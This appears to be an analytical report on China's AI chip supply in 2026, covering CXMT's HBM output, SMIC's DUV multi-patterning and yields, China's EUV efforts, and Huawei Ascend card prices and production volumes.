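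Some foreign HBM still reaches China. SemiAnalysis reported that distributors had shipped it inside non-working chips, from which buyers could unsolder the memory. It believed in 2025 that publicity had stopped this trade, but Wang and colleagues say other shipments continue through third countries. Epoch AI used unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue to estimate the smuggled supply at enough HBM for about 80,000 Huawei chips in 2026. It calls this estimate highly speculative, since revenue can rise for other reasons.

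HBM smuggled into China through the grey market usually costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), which cites Reuters. At three times Epoch AI's figure of $15 a gigabyte, 144 gigabytes would cost about $6,500, as much as Nvidia spends on making a whole B200. Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips in 2026 partly for this reason.

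### How much HBM China can make

Wang and colleagues forecast how many wafers CXMT will start each month for HBM:

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | All CXMT wafers a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

At SK Hynix's density, a wafer holds about 640 two-gigabyte HBM3 dies. A total yield of 25% would leave 160 good dies, enough for 20 eight-layer stacks. CXMT would then make about 600,000 stacks a month from 30,000 wafers, and would need almost two years at that rate to replace the stockpile.

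Even 30,000 wafers by the end of 2026 now looks optimistic. In October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that CXMT had sent customers samples of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, and planned limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like the older HBM3. On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei says it has its own HBM but has not disclosed who makes it.

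Estimates of China's output in 2026 differ by a factor of about seven. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* forecast about 7 million stacks, enough for 600,000 AI chips (the figure is labelled as dies, but the arithmetic works only for stacks). SemiAnalysis forecast about 2 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei chips using Chinese HBM, with four stacks each, implies about 1 million stacks for Huawei, which Epoch AI assumes gets most of the supply. Epoch AI treats the forecast wafer numbers as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. These two adjustments cut its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and the reports from October and November suggest both were right.

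CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM, because ordinary DRAM earns it a higher margin and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. It raised money on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026 to upgrade its factories and develop DRAM, and its prospectus did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM anyway, because Chinese AI chips need the memory.

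Equipment is less of an obstacle for high-bandwidth memory than for logic dies. CXMT stockpiled equipment in 2024, and its newest process is equivalent to one that Micron ran without EUV lithography. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover the tools that fill the vias with metal, but not most of the tools for thinning, aligning and bonding dies. Several Chinese companies are also developing stacking equipment, although Tom's Hardware warns in *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* that stacking could still limit output.

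### What would make Chinese HBM cheap

Yield comes first. SK Hynix's gross margin was about 60% in 2025, so a stack that it sold for $100 cost very roughly $40 to make, at a yield of 70%. If CXMT's wafers cost the same to process, the cost of a similar stack would depend on its yield as follows:

| CXMT's yield | Cost of a stack that SK Hynix sells for $100 |
|---|---|
| 25% | $112 |
| 40% | $70 |
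| 56% | $50 |
| 70% | $40 |

The first row is consistent with Popa's report that CXMT's HBM3E will probably cost more than similar foreign products. CXMT would need a yield of about 56% to break even at half the foreign price. Its real costs are probably higher, since it also spends more than its rivals on ordinary memory.

If CXMT increases its HBM output steadily between the year-end figures in the forecast, its cumulative output will grow about sevenfold, or nearly three doublings, between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. At Irwin and Klenow's learning rate, a 20% fall in cost with each doubling, the cost would fall from $112 to about $60 over that period and reach $50 around the end of 2029. A slow start in 2026 would push these rough dates back, while engineers hired from Samsung or SK Hynix might bring them forward.

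Lower production costs will not bring down the price of HBM while Chinese buyers are paying several times the foreign price on the grey market, because CXMT can charge nearly the grey-market price until supply meets demand. Epoch AI works through an optimistic case in which Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Other estimates of China's total DRAM capacity in 2030 are closer to 1.4 million wafers a month.

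Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) gives a more optimistic forecast, with China self-sufficient in ordinary memory by 2027 and in memory of about HBM4 quality by 2028. But that forecast, written in May, assumed that CXMT was already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E. CXMT still had not reached volume production six months later, so 2029 or 2030 is a better guess for cheap Chinese HBM.

A glut of ordinary memory could speed this up. CXMT now gives up profit on every wafer it moves to HBM, but if DRAM prices fell as Chen predicts, HBM would become the more profitable use of its factories. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have the same reason to switch, and already get good yields. Foreign AI chipmakers would therefore probably get cheaper HBM from these companies before they got any from CXMT, whose best HBM performs about two generations behind the HBM4 in Nvidia's newest chips.

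## Making advanced chips in China without the best lithography machines

Chinese AI chips also need logic dies, and SMIC has to make them without EUV machines, which the Dutch government does not let ASML sell to China. It instead uses older DUV machines and repeats some steps to make finer lines than they can print in one pass. This lets SMIC make chips of roughly the density TSMC reached several years ago, but it slows production, wastes more silicon and gets harder with each new process.

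### Printing finer lines than the light allows

The pitch of a pattern is the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The smallest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one pass is

pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With light of 193 nanometres, the limit is about 71 nanometres, and factories usually stay closer to 80. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so its limit is about 20.

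SemiAnalysis cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, which SMIC made with N+3, its most advanced process in mass production. The results are in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026):

| Part of the chip | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Fins, the thin ridges that carry current through the transistors | 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Finest wires, just above the transistors | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
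| Next two layers of wires | 38 and 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Wider wires further up | 80 to 82 nm | One pass |

Multi-patterning covers several ways of printing one layer in stages. For the finest layers SMIC uses self-aligned quadruple patterning, which Notebookcheck, a technology news site, also credits for the density of the Kirin 9030. To make the fins, SMIC would go through these steps:

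1. Print lines with a pitch of 128 nanometres and etch them into a temporary layer.
2. Coat the lines with a thin film, then etch away the flat parts of the film so that only a narrow wall remains on each side of every line.
3. Remove the original lines. Each has left two walls behind, so the pitch is now 64 nanometres.
4. Coat the walls and repeat the process, which halves the pitch again to 32 nanometres.
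5. Print once more to mark the pieces that the design does not need, remove them, and etch the remaining pattern into the silicon.

The film sets the width of the final lines, so they can be much finer than the lines the machine printed. But the technique produces only evenly spaced parallel lines, and designers have to fit their circuits to that pattern.

### What the extra steps cost

The more exposures each wafer needs, the fewer wafers a lithography machine can process. Suppose a DUV machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time. It then makes about 100,000 exposures a month, enough for 2,500 wafers if each needs 40 exposures, but only about 1,700 if a denser process needs 60. Quadruple patterning also adds many coating and etching steps, so the factory needs more machines for those steps.

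Each step can also add flaws. If 20 extra steps each left 0.005 flaws per square centimetre, the yield of a 400 square millimetre die would fall by a third. Misalignment causes further losses, because a cut that lands a few nanometres off target can remove part of the wrong line. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's finest wires were visibly narrower at the bottom than at the top, which suggests the process is hard to control. TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV for some layers, reaches nearly the same density with an easier wire spacing of 40 nanometres and no quadruple patterning in the wiring.

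SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. TSMC takes about three months with similar processes. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month would therefore have 80,000 unfinished wafers at a time instead of 30,000, and it would have to pay for them before it could sell the chips.

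The delay also slows learning. SMIC's engineers can measure wafers along the way, but they wait most of a year to see how a change affects finished chips. They therefore get between one and two full rounds of improvement a year, compared with four at TSMC.

### How dense SMIC's chips are

Chip designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of transistors that sit in rows of fixed height. The size of a cell depends mainly on this height and on the pitch of the gates, the parts that switch the transistors on and off. Density therefore rises as the product of cell height and gate pitch falls. Ahmad and Wagner measured both on N+3 and N6, and estimated them for SMIC's next two processes:

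| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 163.6 |

The N+2 and N+4 densities are calculated from each process's dimensions. For N+4, (228 × 57) / (198 × 54) = 1.215, and 113.4 × 1.215 = 137.8.

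The measurements suggest that N+3 is a very dense 7 nm process, though some reports call it 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also puts it well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TSMC's N3P, used for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, about twice as many as N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, because TSMC plans to introduce a 1.6 nm process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm one by 2029.

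N+4 would roughly match TSMC's first 5 nm process, but would be a harder step than the one from N+2 to N+3. SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wires and fit the transistors into a shorter cell. For N+5, SMIC might have to supply power through the back of the wafer, which means grinding the silicon very thin and lining up new connections with the transistors on the other side. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is possible, but expect each process to be more expensive than the last and leave less room for error.

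Density is also a poor guide to electricity use. Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more work on a standard test than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030, while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Apple's design, but its chips also use newer TSMC processes that need less power for the same speed.

### Why SMIC needs small dies

The yield formula introduced earlier, e^(−A × D), shows why large AI dies are a particular problem for SMIC. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, an earlier Huawei phone chip with a 137 square millimetre die. Solving for D gives −ln(0.7) / 137, or about 0.26 flaws per square centimetre. At that flaw rate, the yield would be 35% for a 400 square millimetre die and 12% for an 800 square millimetre die.

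Larger dies lose out twice, because fewer of them fit on a wafer. The number of dies that fit on a 300-millimetre wafer is roughly

π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the wafer's edge. The formula ignores the narrow gaps between dies. The table uses this formula and an invented cost of $10,000 per processed wafer.

| Die area | Dies on a wafer | Yield | Good dies | Cost per good die | Cost per 100 mm² of working silicon |
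|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 459 | 70% | 321 | $31 | $23 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 35% | 51 | $200 | $50 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 | $700 | $105 |
| 800 mm² (similar to Nvidia's B200) | 65 | 12% | 8 | $1,240 | $155 |

Two 400-square-millimetre dies cost about $400, while a single die with the same total area costs about $1,240. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes joining small dies with advanced packaging as the way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields and large volumes. The packaging adds expense, and signals travel more slowly between dies than within one.

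These yields are only illustrative, since Epoch AI's 70% is an assumption. The formula also tends to underestimate yields for large dies, because flaws cluster and designers include spare cores that can replace broken ones. But *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), a survey of Chinese chipmaking in the journal American Affairs, reports fewer than ten good Ascend dies per wafer out of about 60, which is close to the last row of the table.

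TSMC's flaw rate appears to be about a quarter of the rate in SMIC's example. Epoch AI assumes a 60% yield for Nvidia's 800 square millimetre dies, which implies about 0.06 flaws per square centimetre.

SMIC could therefore cut its costs a lot by learning. If it halved its flaw rate, the yield of a 400 square millimetre die would rise from 35% to 59%, and each good die would cost 41% less. Solar manufacturers had much less to gain from raising yields.

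But, as with Nvidia's chips, cheaper logic dies would barely lower the price of the finished product. At the hypothetical wafer cost, the two dies in an Ascend 950 cost about $400, or 2% of the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. If SMIC's wafers cost three times as much, the share would still be only 6%. Poor yields matter mainly because they reduce the number of chips that SMIC can make. On these figures, one SMIC wafer provides enough dies for about 25 Ascend 950s, and one TSMC wafer provides enough for about 19 B200s. If the dies of Nvidia's newer B300 yield as well as the B200's, a TSMC wafer of B300 dies provides about five times as much low-precision computing as the SMIC wafer.

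### How many advanced wafers SMIC makes

Estimates of China's capacity at 7 nm and below differ widely:

- In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 wafers a month at SMIC by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative.
- In February 2026 the newspaper Nikkei reported that China was making fewer than 20,000 and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Some of Nikkei's sources said Beijing also aimed to add another 500,000 by 2030.
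- The bank UBS put capacity at 28 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* concludes that SMIC's 7 nm lines must make considerably fewer.
- According to *Innovation under Pressure*, SMIC has enough ASML machines for about 70,000 wafers a month, split between two Shanghai factories, and new lines at Hua Hong and Huawei could bring China's total close to 100,000 by the end of 2026.

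The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. Nikkei's sources described output, SemiAnalysis forecast capacity, and the 70,000 figure is what SMIC's lithography machines could support if it had everything else it needed. SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 is still hard to reconcile with the UBS estimate, which also includes older processes. Actual output in late 2026 is probably somewhere between 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month.

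Whether that is enough depends on the yield. Making a million Ascend 950s a year takes two million good dies. At 51 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process about 3,300 wafers a month, ignoring packaging failures. At eight per wafer, it would need about 21,000, which is more than Nikkei's figure for the whole country. The same factories make Huawei's phone chips, and 40 million of those a year would take about another 10,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis noted that SMIC devoted relatively little of its capacity to Ascend dies in 2025 because phone chips were better business.

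The lack of HBM limits Huawei's Ascend production more than SMIC's capacity does, but other Chinese designers are short of logic dies. Fifteen of them were competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity in July, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Under government pressure, SMIC has given most of its advanced capacity to Huawei. It agreed to make only limited amounts for firms such as Biren and Moore Threads, which American rules bar from using TSMC.

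*Innovation under Pressure* also cites a calculation by the analyst TP Huang that 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each would give three million AI dies a year. This is correct only if the 100,000 wafers are a full year's output. At 100,000 wafers a month, the same yield would give 36 million dies a year.

SMIC can raise prices for customers who can't go elsewhere. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) attributes the company's strong position partly to American sanctions, which have given it a captive market for AI chips. TrendForce reported that SMIC planned to keep about 5% of its capacity for research and might add machines to existing factories that have space. Goldman Sachs expects China's supply of advanced wafers to grow by 46% a year until 2035 while demand grows by 17%, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's advanced chip supply to surge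 by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*.

Other Chinese foundries could compete with SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. Huawei is equipping its own factories in Shenzhen and Dongguan, and SemiAnalysis cited reports that these could together make more than SMIC by 2026. *Innovation under Pressure* forecast only limited 7 nm production at one Shenzhen site by late 2026, after struggles with yields at the much easier 14 nm generation. This more cautious forecast is more believable because Huawei has little experience of running chip factories.

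### Lithography machines from ASML and from China

All of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production uses ASML's DUV machines, according to Patel. One of these models, the NXT:1980, can print 7 nm-class chips, and ASML can still ship it to some SMIC factories. SemiAnalysis thinks the machine could probably print more advanced chips if a government covered the cost of slow production and poor yields. Chinese companies bought large stocks of equipment before export controls tightened. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking tools in 2022, but spent $7.3 billion on them in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

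China's own DUV machines are several years behind. The state-backed company SMEE was supposed to finish a machine for 28 nm chips in late 2022, but SMIC received the first such machine only in the summer of 2025. In early 2026 SMIC was testing a DUV machine from a newer company, Yuliangsheng, that uses the same 193-nanometre light and water film as ASML's best DUV machines. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, owns half of Yuliangsheng.

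If Yuliangsheng's machine becomes accurate enough, SMIC could use it with multi-patterning to make 7 nm chips, as it does with ASML's machines. But multi-patterning needs much more precise alignment than ordinary 28 nm production. SMIC has no urgent need to risk using the new machine, because it already has enough ASML machines for the hardest layers of its 7 nm process.

### The Chinese EUV prototype

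Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to a Reuters report summarised by TrendForce. They used parts from older ASML machines and had help from former ASML engineers. The prototype generates EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

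ASML's machines make EUV light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin, and the Chinese prototype appears to do the same. An EUV machine must also steer the light in a vacuum with extremely smooth mirrors, because air and glass absorb it. Tin from the light source can dirty and ruin the mirrors. Engineers taking parts from old DUV machines can reuse the systems that move and position the wafer, but not the lenses.

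A factory also needs light-sensitive chemicals, nearly flawless masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and machines to draw those masks. Intel-owned IMS Nanofabrication and the Japanese firm NuFlare lead the market for mask-drawing machines. *Innovation under Pressure* found no Chinese company with a comparable machine proven in production.

Its most optimistic scenario has Huawei's factories making small numbers of chips below 5 nm with EUV in 2027. That scenario depends on unconfirmed accounts from industry insiders that SiCarrier has had a complete prototype since about early 2025 and is already building a production process around it. ASML's history suggests a slower pace. Patel says ASML had EUV working to some degree in the early 2010s, then took another five to seven years to reach mass production. If the Chinese machine makes its first working chips in 2028 and then takes as long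 as ASML's did, mass production would begin between 2033 and 2035. Chinese engineers could move faster because they know the design works, but they also have to recreate the supply chain that ASML could buy from.

### Etching, deposition and inspection

Multi-patterning shifts much of the work from lithography to etching and deposition (adding thin films), where Chinese toolmakers are stronger. AMEC leads in advanced etching and had more than 5,000 etching chambers installed by the end of 2024. Naura makes a wider range of tools, covering etching, deposition and heat treatment. Both replaced American suppliers at the memory makers YMTC and CXMT after export controls cut off the memory makers' access to American tools. This gave AMEC and Naura production experience that a chipmaker with a free choice of suppliers would probably never have offered them, and both have since moved from copying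 foreign tools to improving their own.

Chinese makers of solar equipment followed a similar path, but chipmaking tools are harder to copy and Beijing is applying more pressure. In late 2025 officials began telling companies informally that at least half of the tools in new factories should be Chinese. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, officials usually reject proposals below that share. They are more flexible about advanced factories, where Chinese tools may not exist or may be scarce.

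Inspection has long been a weak point for Chinese toolmakers. An older study by Georgetown University's CSET listed it with lithography and measurement among the fields where they were furthest behind. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that Chinese measurement tools now work well with multi-patterning, but gives less evidence for this than it does for etching. Poor inspection raises costs directly, because engineers have to find flaws before they can fix them.

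### What China may be able to make by 2030

Patel is sure that China will make complete DUV machines by 2030. He guesses that it could make about 100 a year, compared with the hundreds ASML makes now, but calls this "a shot in the dark". He also expects Chinese EUV machines to work by then, but not to be in large-scale production. Epoch AI expects China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines to succeed only after 2030, which would leave SMIC unable to go beyond the equivalent of a 5 nm process this decade.

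The two forecasts are compatible. Both imply that Chinese chips will stay one or more generations behind in density, and Patel adds that China may be able to make a great many of them. At the earlier rate of 2,500 wafers a month per machine, 100 DUV machines could print 250,000 wafers a month, several times China's present advanced output. Two years' production of machines would cover the reported goal of adding 500,000 wafers a month. The real number would be lower, because the first Chinese machines would probably be slower than ASML's and many would go to memory and older-generation factories.

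That much extra capacity would make a surplus of Chinese logic dies possible by the early 2030s, even without EUV. The dies would be expensive, because SMIC needs about twice as much silicon as TSMC does with N3P for the same number of transistors, and loses more of it to defects. But logic dies are a small enough part of the cost of an AI chip that the chip's price could still fall a long way.

### Stacking logic layers

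Huawei also plans to make up for SMIC's low transistor density with a technique it calls LogicFolding. The manufacturer divides a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, so that many signals cross a tiny vertical gap instead of travelling along the surface. The shorter wires need fewer amplifiers to keep signals strong, so the chip can run faster or use less power. Stacking the dies also fits more transistors into the same area.

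The connections in LogicFolding have to be extremely close together. The solder bumps usually used in HBM stacks are too large and too far apart, so LogicFolding needs hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its storage chips, and China has big packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu.

China can also still buy most of the tools for stacking wafers. Epoch AI found that American export controls do not cover the machines that align and bond wafers, but they do cover tools for filling the vertical connections needed in stacks of three or more layers. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, earned 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

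Huawei is starting with phone chips. It says its first folded Kirin, in 2026, raises density by 54%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint, and cuts power use by 41%. Its roadmap reaches 400 million by 2031, which it compares with a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner object that Huawei counts the transistors in every layer, while foundries quote the density of a single layer. By the measure they use for ordinary processes, Huawei's 2031 target is 295 million. When every layer is counted, an AMD chip due in 2026 reaches 460 million.

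Stacking also needs more wafers. Two layers contain twice as many transistors because they use twice as much silicon, so LogicFolding does not increase the number of transistors that SMIC can print in a month. It does nothing for the flaw rate either. If a manufacturer bonds two whole wafers without choosing the dies, both dies in a stack have to work, and the yield becomes

e^(−A × D) × e^(−A × D) = e^(−2A × D)

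A stack of two dies has the same yield as a single die twice the size. At the flaw rate used earlier, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only 1% to 2% of stacks made from 800 square millimetre dies would, or about one good stack per pair of wafers. With 400 square millimetre dies, a good stack would cost about $1,100 at the invented wafer price, nearly three times the cost of two separate dies side by side. The manufacturer can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it then has to place each one with extreme accuracy.

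Heat is a further problem for AI chips. A phone chip uses around 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds, and heat from the inner layer has to escape through the other one. Huawei therefore plans to fold several generations of phone chips before it folds an Ascend, a step its roadmap schedules for 2030. Nvidia expects to start shipping its Feynman chips in 2028, and they will reportedly stack logic too. Epoch AI calculates that two layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm process would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times the density of the unstacked Ascend 970 that Huawei plans for the same year.

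## Huawei's Ascend chips and their prices

Huawei's Ascend chips became more expensive during 2026. Huawei has many Chinese rivals, as solar manufacturers did, but neither Huawei nor its rivals could get enough parts for a price war.

### The 910C, the 950PR and the 950DT

Huawei sells its AI chips as cards, which are circuit boards carrying the packaged chip and its supporting components. Three of them mattered in 2026:

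| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Two of about 665 mm² | Two of about 400 mm² | Same as the 950PR |
| Maker of the dies | Largely TSMC | SMIC | SMIC |
| Memory | 128 GB of HBM | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 144 GB or 96 GB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Processing power, H100 = 1 | About 0.8 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Main use | General AI work | Reading users' requests | Training models and writing answers |

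Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a fair comparison uses numbers of the same length. With eight-bit numbers, a 950 reaches about 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) and an H100 reaches 1.98. The 910C has no eight-bit mode, so the comparison uses 16-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the 910C chips, at roughly 300 petaflops, or 0.78 petaflops per chip. An H100 reaches 0.99 with 16-bit numbers.

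Much of the 910C came from outside China. Engineers who took one apart found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had got around American rules by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. Huawei cannot repeat that purchase, so the 910C will probably disappear as the stockpiles run out.

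The 950 depends much more on Chinese factories, and its specifications are weaker than those of the chip it replaces. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers. Epoch AI offers much the same explanation, that Huawei chose smaller dies to get better yields.

The two versions of the 950 differ in their memory. An AI model first processes a user's whole request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading its stored parameters for each piece, so memory speed matters more. Huawei aims the 950PR at the first stage and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

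Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM. Epoch AI doubts this, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies. It suspects the chip uses a cheaper, slower type of memory from CXMT. Sources told Reuters in March that the standard version used ordinary DDR memory.

### Prices through 2026

The March report, carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK as *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), gave a price of about 50,000 yuan for the standard 950PR and about 70,000 yuan for a premium version with HBM. In April the AI company DeepSeek released its V4 model, optimised for Ascend chips. Chinese technology companies rushed to order the 950PR, and its price rose by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware.

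By September all three cards cost more. Reuters obtained these prices from people familiar with the negotiations:

| Card | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Over 80,000 yuan ($11,900) | About a third |
| 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Over 110,000 yuan ($16,400) | At least 22% |
| 950DT | 167,000 to 208,000 yuan in July | Over 250,000 yuan ($37,300) | 20% to 50% |

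The July range for the 950DT is the September price with the reported rise removed. Huawei quoted these prices before the card's general release, so large customers may have paid less.

Other Chinese designers also raised their prices. Beijing-based Cambricon quoted 20% to 30% more than in July for its next chip, the 690, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised theirs by similar amounts. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* reports that Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper it had not announced any price rise. This did not quite deny the Reuters report, which described private quotations.

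The shortage of HBM, which Reuters' sources blamed, can't easily explain the whole increase. The price of a 950DT rose by between $6,200 and $12,400 in two months. Even a $6,200 rise is about what all the card's memory would cost at three times the normal price. The 950DT also costs about $25,000 more than the 950PR, although the two share the same logic dies. Unless Huawei pays far more than three times the normal price for memory, much of the increase is profit from selling a scarce product.

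### How much computing a dollar buys

Huawei's asking price for the 950DT is now nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. The table below divides each card's speed by its price. Speed is in teraflops (trillions of operations a second) for four-bit operations (FP4), which companies often use to run finished models.

| Card and price | FP4 teraflops per dollar | Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) |
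|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 950DT, assumed $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 950DT, September ($37,300) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 950PR, first price ($7,450) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 950PR, September ($11,900) | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 910C, January ($13,400) | Not comparable | 0.24 |
| 910C, September ($16,400) | Not comparable | 0.20 |

At its first price the 950PR was reasonable value, with about 80% as much computing per dollar as the B300 and slightly more bandwidth. By September it offered half as much computing per dollar as the B300 and two-thirds as much bandwidth. At its reported price, the 950DT offers just over half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

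Huawei would have to cut the 950DT's price by 84%, to about $5,900, to match the B300's computing per dollar. That is less than the chip's memory alone would cost at three times the normal memory price. To match the B300's bandwidth per dollar, Huawei would have to cut the price by 46%, to $20,000. It doesn't need to make either cut in China, because American rules keep the B300 off the market there.

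Electricity adds to the gap. The CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, but it has 384 chips to the Nvidia system's 72. Each Ascend therefore uses about three-quarters as much power as each Nvidia chip while doing far less work. If an Nvidia chip and its share of the system use 2 kilowatts, an Ascend uses 1.5, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the Nvidia chip would use about $7,000 of electricity over five years and the Ascend about $5,300. With that electricity included, a petaflop from the 950PR would cost about 2.5 times as much as one from the B300, compared with twice as much for the cards alone.

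Software losses are harder to measure. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. On paper it should manage about 79%, so it lost roughly a quarter of its expected performance. If the 950PR lost the same share, the gap in cost per petaflop would widen to more than three times. Software can have an even larger effect. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much output after engineers changed the program that ran the model.

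Huawei's CANN software is improving. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek now runs V4 on Ascend. The 950 also adds hardware support for the style of programming that Nvidia's CUDA uses, and testers told Reuters that this made it easier to move their models. Buyers are therefore starting to treat Ascend and Nvidia chips as interchangeable for running models, though much less so for training.

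Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. At the September price, that many 950DTs would cost about $305 million, excluding cables and switches. Distant chips in such a system share network links that can become congested, so the software has to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works.

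The next chip, the Ascend 960, will be on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei promises double the performance, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the dies with the same N+3 process. Most of the gain would then have to come from putting more silicon in each package, which improves the chip but does little to increase the computing Huawei gets from each wafer.

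### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, probably not HBM | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

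The total of 880,000 H100-equivalents is less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Measured by processing power, nearly two-fifths of the total comes from the 910C, so Huawei will have to replace that computing power with newer chips to keep its total output from falling once the foreign parts run out.

Huawei compares somewhat better on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that the 950DTs with Chinese HBM will provide 1.4% as much bandwidth as all of Nvidia's 2026 chips. The full 1.5 million Ascends have about four times the bandwidth of those 950DTs, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total.

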